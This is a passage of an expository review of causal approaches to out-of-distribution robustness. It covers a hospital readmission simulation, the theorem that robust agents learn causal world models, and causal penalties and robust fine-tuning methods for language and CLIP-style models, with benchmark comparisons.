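In a small linear example of the effect, a patient's risk score is the sum of four independent parts: laboratory results with variance 1, insurance type with variance 0.25, hospital policy with variance 1, and noise with variance 1. The artefact equals the policy part plus further noise with variance 1.

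| Inputs | Lowest risk |
|---|---|
| Laboratory results, insurance type, artefact | 1.5 |
| Laboratory results, hospital policy | 1.25 |
| Laboratory results, insurance type, hospital policy | 1 |

The second model beats the first because it observes the policy directly. It loses 0.25 relative to the third because it ignores insurance type. Dropping the artefact does not reduce accuracy once the policy is known. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that the models have unequal inputs, but reply that an engineer knows to include the hospital because of the causal graph. This is a fair defence of causal analysis as a guide to collecting data, but much weaker evidence that a causal constraint preserves accuracy when every method has the same inputs.

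Giving a model the hospital's identity may not help much at a new hospital. The simulation labels the hospitals 0, 1 and 2, so a linear model can extend the difference between the first two to the third. Real hospitals have no such order, and a model can't learn the effect of a new hospital's policies from the hospital's name.

The partly causal method had the advantage of training on data from hospitals 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Hospital 2 lay inside that range, while the causal model had to extrapolate to it from hospitals 0 and 1. Binkyte and colleagues attribute the partly causal method's robustness to this variety of environments, not to the graph. None of the three non-causal methods was designed for robustness, so the simulation doesn't show how ordinary training would do with the same extra hospitals.

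They present the simulation as an illustration and list many of its limits. The system is linear, they gave the causal model the correct graph, and they tried only one set of coefficients. They therefore do not claim that the pattern would hold under other choices.

### What a robust agent must know

Binkyte and colleagues also cite a theorem from Richens and Everitt (2024). *Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that any agent that makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that makes decisions to maximise some utility, so a classifier is an agent.

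The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that the utility depends on, and that the best decision changes with the distribution. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value or adding a constant. The agent must cope with such interventions on every variable, and with random mixtures of them. It knows which shift has occurred.

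If an agent's decisions are optimal under all these shifts, an observer can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility, except in finely tuned cases. The agent's regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. When regret is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities are at most roughly proportional to it.

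The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a forecaster without instruments must say "rain" or "dry" and scores a point for being right. We announce that a machine will force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is r, the total chance is q + (1 − q)r, and an ideal forecaster switches to "rain" when the total passes one half. If the forecaster switches at q = 0.375, r must therefore be 0.2.

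Next, we announce that the machine will also force the air pressure down. If the forecaster's switch moves to q = 0.17, we can infer that the chance of rain at low pressure is 0.4, so pressure influences rain. If we announce instead that someone will force every umbrella open, the switch stays at 0.375, which shows that umbrellas don't influence rain.

The theorem shows that an agent that is already robust has causal knowledge. It doesn't imply that a causal penalty makes a model robust. Richens and Everitt also prove a result in the other direction, but it assumes an accurate causal model of all the relevant variables and a known shift. A penalty such as IRM's produces a single predictor, which contains far less information than such a model.

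The agent in the theorem also behaves differently from an invariant predictor. A forecaster who knows the variance v of the interference would give the umbrellas a weight of 0.5 at v = 0 and 0.083 at v = 10. The causal predictor ignores them in both cases, so its regret at v = 0 is 0.5. An agent with very low regret would have to use the umbrellas and adjust their weight after each shift. It would lose no ID accuracy, because it would know when nothing had changed.

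A forecaster who doesn't know v and must choose one fixed weight can't do this. The best compromise between v = 0 and v = 10 is a weight of about 0.20, which gives a regret of about 0.18 in both cases. Richens and Everitt point out that unknown shifts are harder to handle than known ones, so an agent that achieved low regret under unknown shifts would need the same causal knowledge. In this example, no fixed linear predictor achieves low regret for both values of v, whatever the forecaster knows about causes.

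Richens and Everitt warn that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't help if the training data can't identify one. With unlimited examples of inputs X and labels Y from one environment, a learner can estimate their joint distribution, but it can't tell whether X causes Y or Y causes X without further assumptions. Unlabelled inputs from shifted environments can in principle determine the direction of causation.

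The range of shifts a model must handle also matters. A model that only has to work with a new scanner doesn't need to be robust to interventions on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to reveal only part of the causal model.

### Causal penalties in large pretrained models

Binkyte and colleagues extend their argument to foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Nobody can draw a causal graph of everything in a web-sized text dataset. They therefore expect these models to rely mostly on what they call implicit causal integration, which encourages causal behaviour through varied environments, edited examples or training objectives. They expect explicit integration, which uses a graph, to be limited to particular components or behaviours.

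The evidence they cite for causal regularisation in language models mostly concerns other goals. As they describe the studies, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reduced gender-biased associations with occupations, and Madhavan and colleagues (2023) used a penalty based on a structural causal model to make generated text less toxic. A less biased or less toxic model isn't necessarily more accurate after a distribution shift.

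In text classification, a penalty can target the influence of a single word. *CausalSent* (2025) gives the example of film reviews, where the word "love" goes with an 18.4 per cent higher chance of a positive review. Some of that association comes from the surrounding words. A causal penalty discourages differences between how much the model's output changes when "love" is present and an estimate of the word's own effect. If the estimate is too low, the penalty will remove real evidence about the reviewer's opinion.

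Causal Attention Tuning, the method in *CAT* (2025), instead guides a language model's attention, the weight the model gives to each word when processing the others. One test used artificial cancer-risk records in which only some factors caused the risk. The other factors rose and fell with the causal ones in training, but the OOD test broke that link. With a medium-sized training set, the ordinary model reached 90 per cent ID accuracy but did poorly OOD. With a large one, it still gave similar attention to causal and spurious factors.

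Directing more attention to the causal words improved generalisation up to a point, but too much attention to them conflicted with what the model had learned in pretraining and made generalisation worse. As in earlier methods, the user has to choose how strongly to direct attention. Because the causal factors alone produced the risk, this test gives little information about cases where a shortcut provides evidence that the causes don't.

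*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) reports gains in both in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. Its method separates identifying the events in a question from intervening on them. Models with about 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned this way on only 100 examples, could outperform both models fine-tuned in the ordinary way and larger language models on questions about causal inference and logic.

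This is good evidence that a causally motivated method can improve both kinds of performance, but the method changes the data rather than adding a penalty. The tasks are also favourable, because formal rules determine the answer to a logic question, so ignoring familiar associations between the events needn't remove useful evidence. Ignoring such associations when diagnosing from an unclear scan could. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports better results than earlier methods on real fine-tuning tasks. Its method aims to remove a spurious correlation while keeping the underlying factors that the model represents.

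For vision-language models such as CLIP, a penalty can damage the pretrained features that make the model robust. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that enforcing the same representation across environments throughout the image network can cause it to lose features learned in pretraining. The paper's own method lets the network represent the environment but discourages the final decision from depending on it. This method held up better than ordinary fine-tuning as the shift grew. On the most extreme shifts, however, every method that updated the whole network did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning, and methods that changed only a few weights did best.

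A causal penalty for these models would also have to compete with strong non-causal methods. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compares several of these methods on a smaller CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. The paper's own method, GRACE, targets the curvature of the loss and the alignment of the model's features.

| Method | ID | Average OOD | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 63.4% | 57.4% | 8.8% |
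| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 56.6% | 9.0% |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2% | 58.1% | 9.0% |
| TPGM, another robust fine-tuning method | 74.1% | 57.6% | 8.9% |
| PMG-AFT, an adversarial fine-tuning method | 58.2% | 43.4% | 19.6% |
| GRACE | 74.2% | 57.0% | 22.4% |

GRACE was 0.7 points less accurate ID than ordinary fine-tuning, but 0.4 points more accurate OOD and 13.5 points more accurate under attack. PMG-AFT, an older adversarial method, lost almost 17 points ID and gained less under attack. GRACE therefore avoided most of that loss without a causal model. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), however, tested vision-language models on natural but difficult images, and found that targeted fixes such as adversarial training improved robustness, though often with trade-offs.

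### Scale, varied data and the burden of proof

Binkyte and colleagues describe a dominant rival view that developers should improve models by scaling them up and that causal methods are impractical. They reply that causal guidance can be feasible and needs less data. Gui and Ji's results with 100 examples support the claim about data on formal tasks.

The best evidence for the rival view is CLIP, which gained far more robustness to natural shifts from its varied training data than any model has from an invariance penalty. The partly causal method in the readmission simulation also owed its robustness to variety. But variety helps mainly when it includes the kind of change the model will face, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found when they studied CLIP's performance on drawings.

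Architecture can also affect robustness. In *CLIMP* (2026), image networks using the Mamba architecture scored 48.1 and 49.8 per cent on ImageNet-O, one of five shifted test sets, while a standard CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data scored 42.3 per cent. This result on one test set weakens the case for scale, but it doesn't support causal regularisation, because the change of architecture involved no causal penalty.

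Implicit causal methods share a weakness with scaling. Binkyte and colleagues concede that if every training environment has the same hidden confounding, these methods may learn a spurious but stable correlation. For example, if every hospital in the training data sends its sickest patients to the same type of scanner, comparing hospitals won't reveal that the scanner is a shortcut. An explicit causal graph could encode this knowledge, but a wrong graph can impose the wrong invariance, and graphs become harder to specify as variables are added. In foundation models, several concepts can also share one internal representation, so it is hard to remove one without disturbing the others.

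Binkyte and colleagues also note that most evaluations measure performance on observed data and may miss failures under intervention. They call for shared datasets with causal labels or records of interventions, and for benchmarks that measure several goals together. Nastl and Hardt say it is up to supporters of causal methods to provide real benchmark datasets on which those methods succeed. The readmission simulation can't meet that demand because its data are synthetic. A fair test would give the causal method and its competitors the same inputs and training environments, and report their accuracy both on hospitals used in training and on a new, real hospital.
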